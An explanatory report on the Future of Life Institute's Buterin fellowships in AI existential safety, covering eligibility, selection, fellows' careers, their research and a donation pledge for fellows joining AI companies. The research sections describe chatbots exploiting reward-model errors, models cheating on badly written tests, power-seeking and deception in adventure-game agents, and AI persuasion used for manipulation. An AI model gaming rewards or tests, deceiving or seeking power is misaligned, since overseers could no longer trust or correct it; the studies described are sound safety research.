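A PhD applicant needed a place on a PhD programme, a project that fit FLI's definition of AI existential safety, and a professor who would support it. In 2021, suitable professors were probably scarcer than money. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast that October, Tegmark said that Open Philanthropy and other funders already offered grants for AI safety, but "there are almost no professors who do this". FLI therefore launched a public list of interested academics alongside the fellowships to help applicants look for a supervisor.

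### Who could apply

According to *Welcome to Apply*, a call for the class of 2024 written by current fellows, applicants already enrolled in a PhD had to explain in a research statement how the fellowship would make their existential safety research possible. They could argue that they had no other funding to continue it, or that the money would let them switch to it from another subject. A student with a secure grant for computer vision could therefore qualify, because that grant would not pay for safety research.

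Each of a student's advisors had to confirm support for the student's work on existential safety. A fellow who changed advisor needed a new confirmation to keep the money. FLI required confirmation from only one professor for first-year students, since some departments have them rotate between research groups before choosing one.

The rule makes sense because an advisor strongly influences what a student works on. Even with independent funding, a fellow whose advisor disliked the subject could drift into something else within a year. But the rule also meant that one unsympathetic co-advisor could block an award. The confirmation is also a weak test of a professor's interest in the subject, because it is easy to give and few professors turn down a student who comes with funding. Tegmark told potential applicants that they would be like "a free grad student" to a supervisor.

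The mentor who backed a postdoctoral applicant in writing also had to make sure that the fellow had office space and became part of the local research community. Otherwise, a postdoc with outside funding who isn't part of anyone's project could end up isolated.

FLI still had no geographic limits on applicants or host universities in the last round before the pause, according to ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The call for fellows particularly encouraged women and underrepresented minorities to apply. FLI has not published a breakdown of applicants by country or gender, so it is hard to tell whether the encouragement worked.

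The rules were less clear about academic background. A commenter on mmfli's 2023 call, *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, asked whether people outside computer science and engineering could apply, and got no reply there. FLI's definition might cover a philosopher who analyses how AI could cause a catastrophe. But in 2021 Tegmark described the awards as a way to bring people into computer science PhDs and AI safety postdocs, so FLI probably had computer scientists in mind.

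### From application to award

Candidates applied through FLI's grants website. Current graduate students, at least, had to send a research statement. PhD applicants also needed letters of recommendation, which in 2021 were due a week after the application, according to Daniel Filan, who led the programme. The form included a number of questions, and Andrea Berman of FLI's grants team helped applicants think through their answers. Neither FLI's fellowship pages nor the university notices from Oregon State and Albany list the required documents. A CV and transcripts would be normal for this kind of award, but that is a guess.

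Some universities added steps of their own. The University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* describes a single-step application, which would mean FLI did not ask for a preliminary proposal. But Albany's sponsored-programs office managed the submission and set an internal deadline of 19 December 2025, 17 days before FLI's.

FLI then shortlisted PhD applicants. It has not published how many it shortlisted or its criteria. The refund of fees for up to five PhD applications would be worth about $500 to a shortlisted applicant, since American departments often charge around $100 per application. That is small next to the fellowship but could matter a lot to an applicant from a poor country.

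*Announcing the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety* (2021) says the information session for shortlisted applicants covered research groups that could be "good homes" for their work. To affect where people applied, the session had to take place before the December admissions deadlines, so FLI must have had only a few weeks after its own deadline to shortlist applicants and hold it. FLI's PhD deadline was later from 2022 onwards, which left even less time. FLI still offered the session in autumn 2023, but its current PhD page mentions only the fees.

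An external panel of 25 academics chose the fellows in the first round, according to the *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). Jones did not name the panel members or explain how they scored applications. PhD awards also depended on the applicant's admission to a PhD programme. PhD fellows had to send FLI a progress report of about one page by 1 July each year.

### Nine fellows from almost 100 applications

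The panel chose eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow from almost 100 applications. If the total was 100, the success rate was

9 / 100 = 9%

and if "almost 100" meant 90, it was 10%. Jones gave one total for both awards, so there is no separate rate for PhD students and postdocs. The two could be quite different. If 20 of the 100 applications were for the postdoc, for example, the rates would be 10% for PhD students and 5% for postdocs.

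FLI did not plan to fund a fixed number of fellows. Filan said on the podcast that he had no particular budget within the $25 million programme and did not expect to run out of money for really good applicants. The 9% therefore probably reflects the panel's standards more than a lack of money.

Later classes were much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's annual reports list the winners for the 2023 and 2024 classes, but neither the reports nor the fellowship pages give application numbers.

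| Class | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 | Almost 100 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | Not published |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | Not published |
| 2025 | 2 | None listed | Not published |
| 2026 | 2 | None listed | Not published |

These add up to 17 PhD fellows and four postdocs. FLI's page lists three PhD fellows in the class of 2026, but FLI had already announced one of them in 2023, so the table includes that person only once.

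If FLI received 100 applications in each of the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the success rate was about 4%. But applications could have risen or fallen after the first round. More people were worried about AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which should have increased interest. However, the first round may have attracted students who had wanted this kind of funding for years, leaving fewer of them to apply in the second.

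### Outstanding applications from a handful of universities

In December 2022, a reviewer of second-round PhD applications wrote publicly that most of the applications they saw were outstanding, and that most came from a handful of universities. The reviewer concluded that FLI could probably expand the programme without lowering its quality, and that it might be a good place for other donors to give.

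This is one reviewer's impression of some of the applications. The size of the second panel is not public, but the first had 25 members for about 100 applications. If three people read each application, each reviewer would see about 12. The reviewer also wrote the post to thank FLI, so the account is friendly. Still, the reviewer had just read the applications and could judge them much better than any outsider.

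If most applications were outstanding, FLI could have funded more of the people who had already applied. This argument is fairly strong if the reviewer's sample was typical. The concentration in a few universities suggests that good candidates elsewhere were not applying, so FLI could also have looked for more applicants. But the quality of those missing applicants is unknown. Students at these few universities may write better proposals because they have classmates and professors who already work on the subject, and FLI might have had to give others more help.

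FLI chose three PhD fellows in that round, fewer than half as many as the year before, and has not explained why. The panel may have been stricter than this reviewer, or very good students may have sent proposals that did not fit FLI's definition. Some winners may also have declined the fellowship, since strong applicants often have other offers. FLI's finances could have been a factor too, as it ended 2022 with far less in its own accounts than a year earlier.

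The way news of the fellowships spread may explain some of the concentration. In 2021, FLI announced them on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often discuss existential risk, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI also published a notice. A Berkeley student with friends in AI safety would have been much more likely to hear about them than a student in a department where nobody worked on the subject, especially since applications were open for only a few weeks. By the last round, research offices at two universities not well known for AI existential safety, Albany and Oregon State, were advertising the awards.

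The winners were also concentrated at a few universities, with FLI listing 11 of the 17 PhD fellows at Berkeley, Oxford or Stanford. This is weaker evidence about who hears of the fellowship, because fellows may have studied elsewhere and then chosen those universities for their supervisors, and because the list leaves out unsuccessful applicants. To separate the effects of publicity, quality and selection, FLI would have to publish where both applicants and winners studied before they applied.

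### A directory of possible supervisors

Fellows automatically join FLI's public list, the AI Existential Safety Community. Filan explained on the podcast that the list exists because students could easily find out which professors worked on, say, language processing, but not which ones wanted to supervise work on existential safety. FLI asked professors to fill in a form about their interest, then featured those it thought would make good supervisors.

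In November 2026, the community page of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed 64 faculty members. They include well-known AI researchers such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Philip Torr at Oxford, but also a law professor in San Francisco and a lecturer at a German observatory. FLI tells fellowship applicants to use the page to find a mentor. Applicants still have to check whether a potential mentor has room for a student and can supervise a technical thesis.

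Tegmark, FLI's president, is on the list, so an applicant could in principle request FLI funding to work with him. An external panel reduces this conflict of interest, though FLI has not published its rules for handling it.

FLI does not publish the names of fellows' advisors, so the list alone cannot show how many fellows found a supervisor through it. As a rough check, 15 of the 17 PhD fellows went to a university with at least one professor now on the list. The other two were at the University of Washington and a Max Planck Institute in Germany. Three of the four postdocs also had a listed professor at their host university, and FLI gives no host for the fourth.

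This is consistent with the directory having helped, but it is far from proof. A student at Stanford could easily have an advisor other than the one Stanford professor on the list. Some professors may also have joined the list because they already had a fellow, or long after the fellow arrived.

Of the 64 faculty members, 46 work at institutions where FLI's pages show no fellow doing a PhD or postdoc under the programme. They are in places as varied as Teesside in England, Niagara University in New York and Australia's Sunshine Coast. Some joined recently and had little chance to host a fellow. Even so, so many academics had offered to supervise this work by 2026 that a shortage of willing professors no longer seems a good explanation for the small classes. To fund larger classes, FLI would have needed more applicants who wanted to work with these professors, or a panel more willing to fund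 such applicants.

The community also has a separate list for other researchers, including PhD students and people at companies and non-profits. Members can display their research areas, submit guest posts, apply for travel support and receive invitations to FLI's workshops and networking events. FLI's page shows two guest posts, from August 2024 and February 2025. It does not list how much travel money is available or how many people have received it.

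The second-round reviewer thought the list was useful in itself. Earlier lists of interested academics were hard-to-find spreadsheets, and it was often unclear whether the people on them wanted to be publicly associated with the subject. A public list also helps researchers who live far from the main centres of AI safety. The reviewer met Victor Veitch, a professor at the University of Chicago, through FLI and applied with him for two postdoctoral grants, but later postponed the plan. This is an example of the list helping researchers connect, but one example isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

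Zhijing Jin, a fellow from the first class, is now an assistant professor at Toronto and appears on the faculty list as a possible supervisor. Tegmark had hoped for this in 2021, when he described the programme as a way to produce people who would train the next group of researchers. Most of the fellows have not yet had a chance to become professors, because a student who started a PhD in 2022 would normally finish around 2027.

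### Workshops and gatherings

FLI promised from the start that fellows would be invited to workshops with other researchers. By autumn 2023, it expected fellows to take part in annual workshops and other activities. On its current pages, FLI offers "virtual and in-person events" but doesn't say how often they take place.

FLI's annual reports suggest that some of these events happened. FLI said in its 2022 report that it organised opportunities for fellows to meet each other and other AI researchers. The next report described many chances to gather in 2023, both online and in person. FLI used similar language about 2024 and added that fellows could meet leading AI safety researchers.

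None of the three reports gives a date, place, programme or attendance figure for a fellows' event. Groups of this size could easily meet without a public programme, so the missing details are no reason to think the meetings never took place. But without them, it is impossible to check whether the workshops were annual, or whether fellows had their own events or were invited to larger gatherings.

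Richard Mallah of FLI co-organised AISafety 2022, a workshop held in Vienna on 24 and 25 July 2022 as part of a large AI conference. The speakers included the scientist and author Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Thomas Henzinger. The workshop was not a fellows' event. Jones reported on it in the same newsletter that introduced the first fellows, but did not mention any of them attending.

Fellows have said little in public about what they gained. Chen and Jin strongly recommended the fellowship in October 2022, but FLI had announced their awards only a few months earlier, so they could speak about the application and the money but hardly about the value of several years in the community.

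Some indirect evidence suggests that fellows worked together. FLI's list of results includes a 2023 paper on the limits of training AI with human feedback, and three of its authors were in the first class of fellows. The three were at different universities (MIT, ETH Zurich and Cambridge). The fellowship may have introduced them, but AI safety was a small field in 2023, and they could also have met at a conference or through their advisors.

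## Who are the fellows, and what has their research found?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 17 PhD fellows and four postdoctoral fellows. Four members of the first class now work at AI companies and two are professors, while most of the later fellows are still students. Their papers cover varied subjects, including overfishing by chatbots and the hidden plans of a puzzle-solving program. The fellowship paid for only part of this work.

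### The 21 fellows

The research areas below come mostly from Jones's introduction of the first class and from the fellows' profiles. Oxford calls its PhD a DPhil.

| PhD fellow | Class | University | Research area | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usman Anwar | 2022 | Cambridge | Reinforcement learning, later language models | Final-year PhD student |
| Stephen Casper | 2022 | MIT | Interpretable and robust AI | Assistant professor, Harvard |
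| Xin Cynthia Chen | 2022 | ETH Zurich | Safe reinforcement learning | Unconfirmed |
| Erik Jenner | 2022 | UC Berkeley | Aligning very powerful AI systems | Google DeepMind |
| Zhijing Jin | 2022 | Max Planck Institute | Language models and causality | Assistant professor, Toronto |
| Erik Jones | 2022 | UC Berkeley | Robustness of future systems | Anthropic |
| Alexander Pan | 2022 | UC Berkeley | Alignment and robustness | xAI, while finishing a PhD |
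| Johannes Treutlein | 2022 | UC Berkeley | How AI systems' objectives generalise | Anthropic |
| Yawen Duan | 2023 or 2026 | Cambridge or Oxford | Technical AI governance | Safe AI Forum, and DPhil student |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 2023 | Carnegie Mellon | Interactions between AI agents | Redwood Research |
| Kayo Yin | 2023 | UC Berkeley | Interpretability, signed languages | PhD student |
| Luke Bailey | 2024 | Stanford | Safer and more robust models | PhD student |
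| Angira Sharma | 2024 | Oxford | Robust and interpretable models | DPhil student |
| Samyak Jain | 2025 | UC Berkeley | How neural networks generalise | PhD student |
| Jared Moore | 2025 | Stanford | Social reasoning and alignment | PhD student |
| Lisa Thiergart | 2026 | Oxford | AI security | Head of Security Level 5, and DPhil affiliate |
| Joie Zhang | 2026 | Washington | Safety of AI agents | PhD fellow |

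The record for the postdocs is thinner.

| Postdoctoral fellow | Class | University | Research area | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nisan Stiennon | 2022 | UC Berkeley | Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | Unconfirmed |
| Peter S. Park | 2023 | MIT | How people and AI systems affect each other | Postdoc at MIT in 2024 |
| Ekdeep Singh Lubana | 2024 | Not listed | Not listed | Unconfirmed |
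| Nandi Schoots | 2024 | Oxford | Not listed | Unconfirmed |

Berkeley hosted four of the eight PhD fellows in the first class but only two of the nine in the smaller classes after 2022.

All six PhD fellows at Berkeley had Stuart Russell or Jacob Steinhardt as an advisor. Russell advised Jenner and Treutlein, and he co-advises Jain with Dawn Song, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Samyak Jain*. Steinhardt advised Jones and Pan, and he co-advises Yin with Dan Klein.

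The profiles also give a little evidence on whether FLI's directory of professors matched students with supervisors. At least five PhD fellows had an advisor who is in the directory: the three with Russell, Sharma with Philip Torr, and Anwar with David Krueger. But Jenner had worked at Russell's research centre before starting the PhD, as Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jenner* shows, so he probably didn't need the directory to find Russell.

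Peter S. Park held a postdoctoral fellowship in the MIT lab of Max Tegmark, FLI's president, according to The Conversation's page *Peter S. Park*. Park may well have won it on merit, but this connection makes FLI's lack of published conflict-of-interest rules matter more.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published conflicting details about Yawen Duan's fellowship. One version of its list has 15 PhD fellows and puts Duan at Cambridge in the class of 2023. The current version has 17 and puts him at Oxford in the class of 2026. His FLI profile, *Yawen Duan*, lists a master's degree from Cambridge but no PhD there, and a job at Concordia AI, where he worked with Shanghai AI Lab on a framework for managing AI risks. He may have won the award in 2023, taken the job instead of the Cambridge PhD, and later brought the award to Oxford, or FLI may have given him a second award. It is unclear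 whether he received any money between 2023 and 2026.

Some fellows have changed subject since FLI chose them. In 2022, Anwar's research included inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which means inferring the rules people follow by watching them do a task. Anwar now mostly studies whether people can monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning. Casper began with tools for finding flaws in neural networks and had moved to technical AI governance by 2025. Both changes seem sensible given how fast language models improved, and a grant tied to the original projects might have prevented them.

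### Where the fellows went

All four fellows who went to AI companies came from Berkeley and the class of 2022. Treutlein has worked at Anthropic since 2024, according to *Johannes Treutlein*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Jenner joined Google DeepMind in February 2025. Jones was a researcher at Anthropic by April 2025, when he contributed to a Singapore government conference, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025). Pan works at Elon Musk's xAI.

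At least three of the four still do safety research. Jenner is on DeepMind's main team working on technical approaches to existential risk, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*. Treutlein looks for weaknesses in alignment methods, and Pan works on safety at xAI. But FLI considers moves like these harmful on balance, and the pledge it now requires about such jobs names all three companies.

Two fellows became professors. Jin is at Toronto, and Casper is an assistant professor of public policy, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper*, which adds that he "never has and never will work for big tech". Two others work at non-profits. Oesterheld joined Redwood Research after finishing his PhD, and Duan works at Safe AI Forum on coordination between China and other countries while doing his DPhil. Thiergart runs Security Level 5, an organisation she founded to help AI companies protect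 their systems from attacks by powerful states. Seven other PhD fellows are students, including Zhang, who was still an undergraduate at Princeton in December 2025. Chen's present post is unconfirmed.

AI companies have hired twice as many PhD fellows as universities have, but the numbers are very small, and nearly all of these hires come from one class because later fellows haven't had time to finish. The categories also overlap. Oesterheld does much of his research at Redwood in collaboration with Anthropic, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, and Thiergart's organisation works with the leading AI companies.

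The early departures probably saved FLI some money. Treutlein and Jenner started their PhDs in 2022 and left within about two and a half years. If their funding stopped when they left, each cost roughly half as much as a fellow who stays for five years.

### Do better reasoners cooperate less?

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and programming. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) examines whether they also cooperate better. Jin's group produced the paper, and the Future of Life Institute lists it among the fellowship's results.

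The experiment used a public goods game. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and can put any number of them into a shared pot. The pot doubles, and the players split it equally regardless of who contributed. If everybody contributes everything, each player ends up with

4 × 20 × 2 / 4 = 40 tokens

If one player keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs, each player receives 30 from the pot. The free rider then has 50 and the others have 30. A player gets back only half of each token they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But if all four do that, each ends with only 20.

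In Piedrahita and colleagues' version, several copies of a language model played over many rounds, choosing between two groups in each. Only one group let players pay to punish or reward each other after seeing who had contributed. Punishment creates a second temptation to free-ride, because everyone benefits when cheats are punished but only the punisher pays. When economists first ran this game with people, most players at first avoided the group with punishments, but nearly all eventually moved there, and contributions rose close to the maximum.

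The language models varied much more. Some reached a high level of cooperation and kept it, some swung back and forth, some cooperated less and less, and some followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. Several ordinary models did well, while OpenAI's o1 series, the best-known reasoning models at the time, did badly. Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning does not automatically improve cooperation.

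That conclusion seems right, but the title goes further by suggesting that reasoning itself is the cause. An o1 model differs from an ordinary one in its training data and fine-tuning as well as its reasoning, and any of these could affect how it plays. A better test is to change only how much a single model reasons. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado did this with GPT-4o in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), and found that asking the model to reason first made it contribute less. This is decent evidence that reasoning reduces contributions, at least in models of that generation.

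It is less clear how models would behave outside the game. A model that recognises a textbook problem may give the textbook answer, which for a selfish player is to contribute nothing. The same model might behave differently when it shares a computing budget with other agents and has instructions to help the whole company.

An earlier paper, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), seems at first to show the opposite. In it, five copies of a model shared a resource, such as a lake with 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents decided how much to catch and then talked to each other. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons.

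The agents can therefore catch 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, forever. Suppose they take 12 each instead:

- In month one they catch 60 tons. The remaining 40 double to 80.
- In month two they catch 60 again. The remaining 20 double to 40.
- In month three they want 60 tons but there are only 40. They take 8 each, and the lake is empty.

Each agent has caught 32 tons. If every agent had taken 10 tons a month, each would have caught 120 tons in a year.

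Most models emptied the lake or ruined the equivalent resource in the other two scenarios, which involved a pasture and pollution. Only the most powerful models ever sustained the resource, and the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was crucial to those successes. Most models failed because they could not work out how their catch would affect the lake in later months. They did considerably better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone took the same amount.

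More capable models did better in the fishing game, while reasoning models did worse in the public goods game. The likely explanation is that a selfish agent that thinks ahead will leave fish in the lake so that it can keep catching them, but will keep its tokens in a single round of the public goods game. If this is right, more capable agents will avoid collective disasters caused mostly by bad planning, but not necessarily those caused by conflicting interests.

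Both papers fit the analytical branch of FLI's definition because they measure a potentially dangerous property of AI systems. The fit is a bit loose, since neither experiment shows how a failure to cooperate would lead to a permanent catastrophe. But both are relevant to the danger Critch stressed, a catastrophe caused by many interacting AI systems.

### A model that never learned the dangerous part

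Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it. Even if the developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests, someone else can retrain it to comply, often cheaply, because the knowledge is still in the model.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats at all. They built a multi-stage filter to find and remove documents about these threats from the training data. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Training from scratch is expensive, but the documents had to be removed before the models could learn from them.

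Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subject without making them worse at unrelated tasks. The filtered models also substantially resisted retraining on text about biological threats, which O'Brien and colleagues continued for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or fragments of words. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few dozen steps, and filtering did more than ten times better than the alternatives in the study.

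A filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody put in front of it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one layer of protection among several. Their models were also small even by the standards of 2025, and a larger model might be able to reconstruct the missing facts from the ordinary biology it needs for legitimate work. Filtering also does little against dangers that don't depend on a particular body of facts. For example, it would be hard to remove everything that could teach a model to deceive people, since so much human writing involves deception.

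The study falls under the technical part of FLI's definition. How well it fits depends on whether a biological attack could permanently end humanity's prospects.

Casper, the second author, had other support besides the fellowship. When he contributed to the same Singapore conference as Jones, a few months before the paper came out, he was also a research resident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Singapore Conference on AI's *Stephen Casper* (2025) lists both the residency and the Buterin fellowship's support for his work.

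### Reading an AI system's plans

In many AI catastrophe scenarios, a system plans several steps ahead without revealing it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Anwar and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of hidden planning in a much simpler system, a neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned the game by trial and error. It was "model-free", meaning that its designers had not given it a simulator for trying out moves in advance, so it had to develop any ability to plan on its own.

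Bush and colleagues took three steps to look for a plan inside the network. They first trained very simple classifiers, called probes, to predict future moves from the network's internal activity. A probe might predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes succeeded, so the internal activity did contain this information. The researchers then watched how the predictions changed as the network processed a puzzle. The plan grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, much like a standard search method in computer science. Finally, they changed the internal activity to represent a different plan, and the network tended to follow the new one.

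The last step matters most because a probe can find information that a network never uses. Bush and colleagues changed the plan and the network's behaviour changed, which showed that it was acting on the plan. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect from a system that plans.

Of the recent studies, this one probably fits FLI's definition best, because being able to read a system's plan helps people judge how it will behave in new situations. The main weakness is that Bush and colleagues knew what to look for, since a plan in Sokoban has to be about boxes and squares. Nobody has a similar list of concepts to look for in a language model that plans to mislead its users.

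A more general tool would let people ask what a model is representing without having to guess first. Pan and two co-authors worked on this in *LatentQA*, which trains a language model to translate internal activity into ordinary language. It is hard to know when the translation is right, because a language model can fluently describe something that isn't there.

### Persuasion without asking questions

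Moore and colleagues studied whether language models can work out what a person knows and wants, and use that to change their mind. This ability is useful for tutoring but dangerous when used to manipulate people.

In their 2025 experiment, a persuader had to get a target to choose one of three proposals by revealing the right information. The target was a simple program that responded rationally to what it learned. In one condition, the persuader was told what the target knew and valued. In the other, the persuader had to find out. Moore (2025) gave these success rates for people and for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI:

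| | People | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Target's knowledge and values revealed | 22% | 78% |
| Target's knowledge and values hidden | 29% | 18% |

The model was far better than people at using the information but worse at getting it. When the target's views were hidden, people asked about its mental state about 40% of the time, with questions such as "What do you want?" Language models did so at most 23% of the time, and often started revealing facts without finding out anything about the target.

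The 18% offers little reassurance. The model could already handle the harder-looking part of the task, and a developer could probably train it to ask questions first, or a user could tell it to. Newer models are also much more capable than o1-preview. And the target was a program, so the experiment didn't test flattery, repetition or any other tactic that works on people but not on a perfectly rational listener.

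The study fits the part of FLI's definition about measuring dangerous properties, since the ability to manipulate people would help an AI system escape human control. But Moore is in the class of 2025 and described the results that July, so most of the work must have happened before the fellowship began.

### The 2023 survey of human feedback

Three fellows from the first class worked together on *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which is now mainly of historical interest. Casper led the paper, and Chen and Anwar were among its more than 30 authors. At the time, companies were using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn raw language models into chatbots, and few researchers had set out the method's problems systematically.

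RLHF has three stages. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The chatbot is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Casper and colleagues described what can go wrong at each stage. People can miss mistakes in answers to hard questions. A single reward model can't represent the preferences of people who disagree with each other. The chatbot may learn to exploit errors in the reward model instead of giving better answers. They also separated problems that better RLHF might solve from those that would require some other method.

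Anwar later worked on the exploitation problem. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models and either penalised answers on which the models disagreed or used only the lowest score. Suppose three reward models give one answer 9, 9 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first has a higher average, 6.7 against 6, but its lowest score is 2. A cautious system chooses the second answer, because the 9s may be errors that the chatbot has learned to exploit. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since all three models can make the same error.

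A bigger change came from outside the fellowship in 2024, when companies began to rely more on training with answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems and programs that have to pass tests. This makes human judgement less important only for tasks with checkable answers, and a model can still cheat on a badly written test. Oesterheld's current research concerns questions that people can only settle by argument because nobody can verify the answer. Casper and colleagues' point about the limits of human judgement still applies to those questions.

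*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a more ambitious survey led by Anwar, followed in 2024. It sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions over 150 pages. Four other fellows (Casper, Jenner, Lubana and Pan) are co-authors, according to Mila's *Alan Chan*. Both surveys fit FLI's definition well, because its first example of analysis is a list of technical problems.

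### Work at the edge of the definition

Some of the fellows' research is less closely connected to extinction. Stanford's publication list, *Papers*, includes three 2026 papers with Moore as first author about chatbots and mental health or users' delusions. This is a serious problem, but a delusion that harms one person is not an existential catastrophe. The work could qualify as existential safety research if Moore used it to study how AI systems distort human judgement more widely.

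Yin works on interpretability and on language technology for signed languages. Her 2025 paper with Steinhardt is about in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Many researchers had credited this ability to induction heads, components that find an earlier instance of a pattern and copy what came next. Yin (2025) reported that a different kind of component, which encodes the task itself, is mainly responsible. The finding is useful for understanding language models, but it could contribute to more capable models as easily as to safer ones, so reviewers applying FLI's definition could reasonably disagree about whether such a paper qualifies.

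Jin's research covers the widest range. Her group has studied content moderation in different countries and whether language models endorse limits on human rights. It has also tested the models for bias towards authoritarian leaders, which matters more for existential safety if AI could help a dictatorship stay in power forever. Future of Life Institute's *Zhijing Jin* makes this connection by listing AI-enabled authoritarianism among her interests. But when FLI chose her, her stated focus was language technology "for social good" and causality, so the panel evidently did not read the definition narrowly.

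By contrast, Pan's first big project as a fellow closely matched FLI's list of examples. In 2023, Pan, Chan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures power-seeking and deception in 134 text-based adventure games with more than half a million scenarios. They found that agents trained to score as many points as possible tended to behave less ethically. Language models labelled the scenarios, which made this scale affordable but means that the scores depend partly on those models' judgement.

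### What can the fellowship take credit for?

FLI's public list of results is a poor guide to the fellows' research. It contains 15 papers, 11 of them from Jin's group, and leaves out most of the work by Pan, Jenner, Yin and others. FLI's page for postdocs shows no results, although Lubana co-wrote the 2024 survey. The lists seem to depend on who sent in their papers.

A place on the list is also weak evidence that FLI paid for the work. One of Jin's papers, *When to Make Exceptions*, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems dates her award to 4 May that year, about two weeks before the conference's paper deadline, so she and her co-authors must have done nearly all the research before any money arrived.

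The larger studies vary a good deal in how much they could owe to FLI.

| Study | Timing | Other contributors or support |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperate or Collapse* | During Jin's PhD fellowship | Five co-authors |
| *Corrupted by Reasoning* | Near the end of Jin's PhD fellowship, or after it | Jin's co-authors did much of the work |
| *Deep Ignorance* | During Casper's fellowship | UK AI Security Institute residency |
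| Hidden planning in Sokoban | During Anwar's fellowship | Open Philanthropy also funded Anwar |
| Persuasion experiment | Mostly before Moore's fellowship | Moore was already at Stanford |
| Survey of human feedback | First year of three fellowships | More than 30 authors |

The newest fellows also did their best-known work before their fellowships. In 2023, Thiergart helped develop activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*. Zhang presented research on the risks of AI hacking agents before starting a PhD. This work helps explain why FLI chose them, but the fellowships did not fund it.

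Even when the timing is right, the research might have happened anyway. Bailey has a Stanford Graduate Fellowship as well as FLI's, and Anwar had two fellowships for AI safety. Both would probably have done similar research without Buterin's money, though perhaps with more teaching or less freedom. Several of the others had supportive advisors at rich universities. The fellows' public profiles rarely show who had no other way to fund this research.

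Two professors from a class of nine is a good result, but it doesn't show that FLI's fellowship helped their careers, because the panel picked people who already looked likely to succeed. Before the award, Jin had studied at several universities and been an intern at Amazon, and Casper had worked at two research groups.

With fairly little work, FLI could test whether the fellowship keeps people in existential safety research or just selects people who would have stayed anyway. It turned down about 90 applications in the first round, and some of those applicants must have come close. FLI could look up what they are doing now and compare the share who stayed in the field with the share of the nine funded fellows who did. The groups would be small and not perfectly matched, but if most of the rejected applicants who came close had gone into other fields, that would be much better evidence for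 the fellowship than any list of papers.

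## What must fellows do if they join an AI company?

Fellows who join a leading AI company within two years of completing the fellowship must donate half of their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to charity. This applies even if they work on safety. Four members of the first class joined such companies, but they won their awards years before the first known copy of this donation pledge.

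### The terms

The pledge begins with the Future of Life Institute's opinion that moving from the fellowship to certain companies is a "net negative for humanity", "even on a safety team". Fellows have to confirm that they are aware of this opinion, but not that they share it. The donation clause then starts with "I therefore agree", which makes more sense for a fellow who does share it.

The pledge covers companies that are both racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI) and, in FLI's words, "not pushing for strong binding AI regulation". AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and ASI would far surpass them. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, but it introduces the list with "including", so the pledge could also cover others, such as Chinese developers and new start-ups.

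The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses the same text for postdocs. But its page on the PhD fellowship in US-China AI governance has no pledge, although the pay is the same. A governance fellow could apparently join OpenAI's policy team and keep the whole salary, while a technical fellow who went there to test models for dangerous behaviour would give up half. FLI doesn't explain the difference. It may expect AI companies to hire many more technical researchers than specialists in US-China relations.

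### Which classes does it bind?

The pledge almost certainly binds the class of 2026, and probably not the classes of 2022 to 2024. It may or may not bind the class of 2025.

The terms that mmfli posted for the round closing in November 2023 don't include the pledge. The earliest evidence for it is Granted AI's *FLI AI Safety Grants*, an undated copy of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) call on a grant-search site. It includes the full pledge, a deadline of 21 November 2025 and a promise to make offers by the end of March 2026. It doesn't include FLI's notice that it will take no applications in autumn 2026, so it probably predates that notice. An older version of FLI's PhD page also has the pledge but lists no fellows from 2026.

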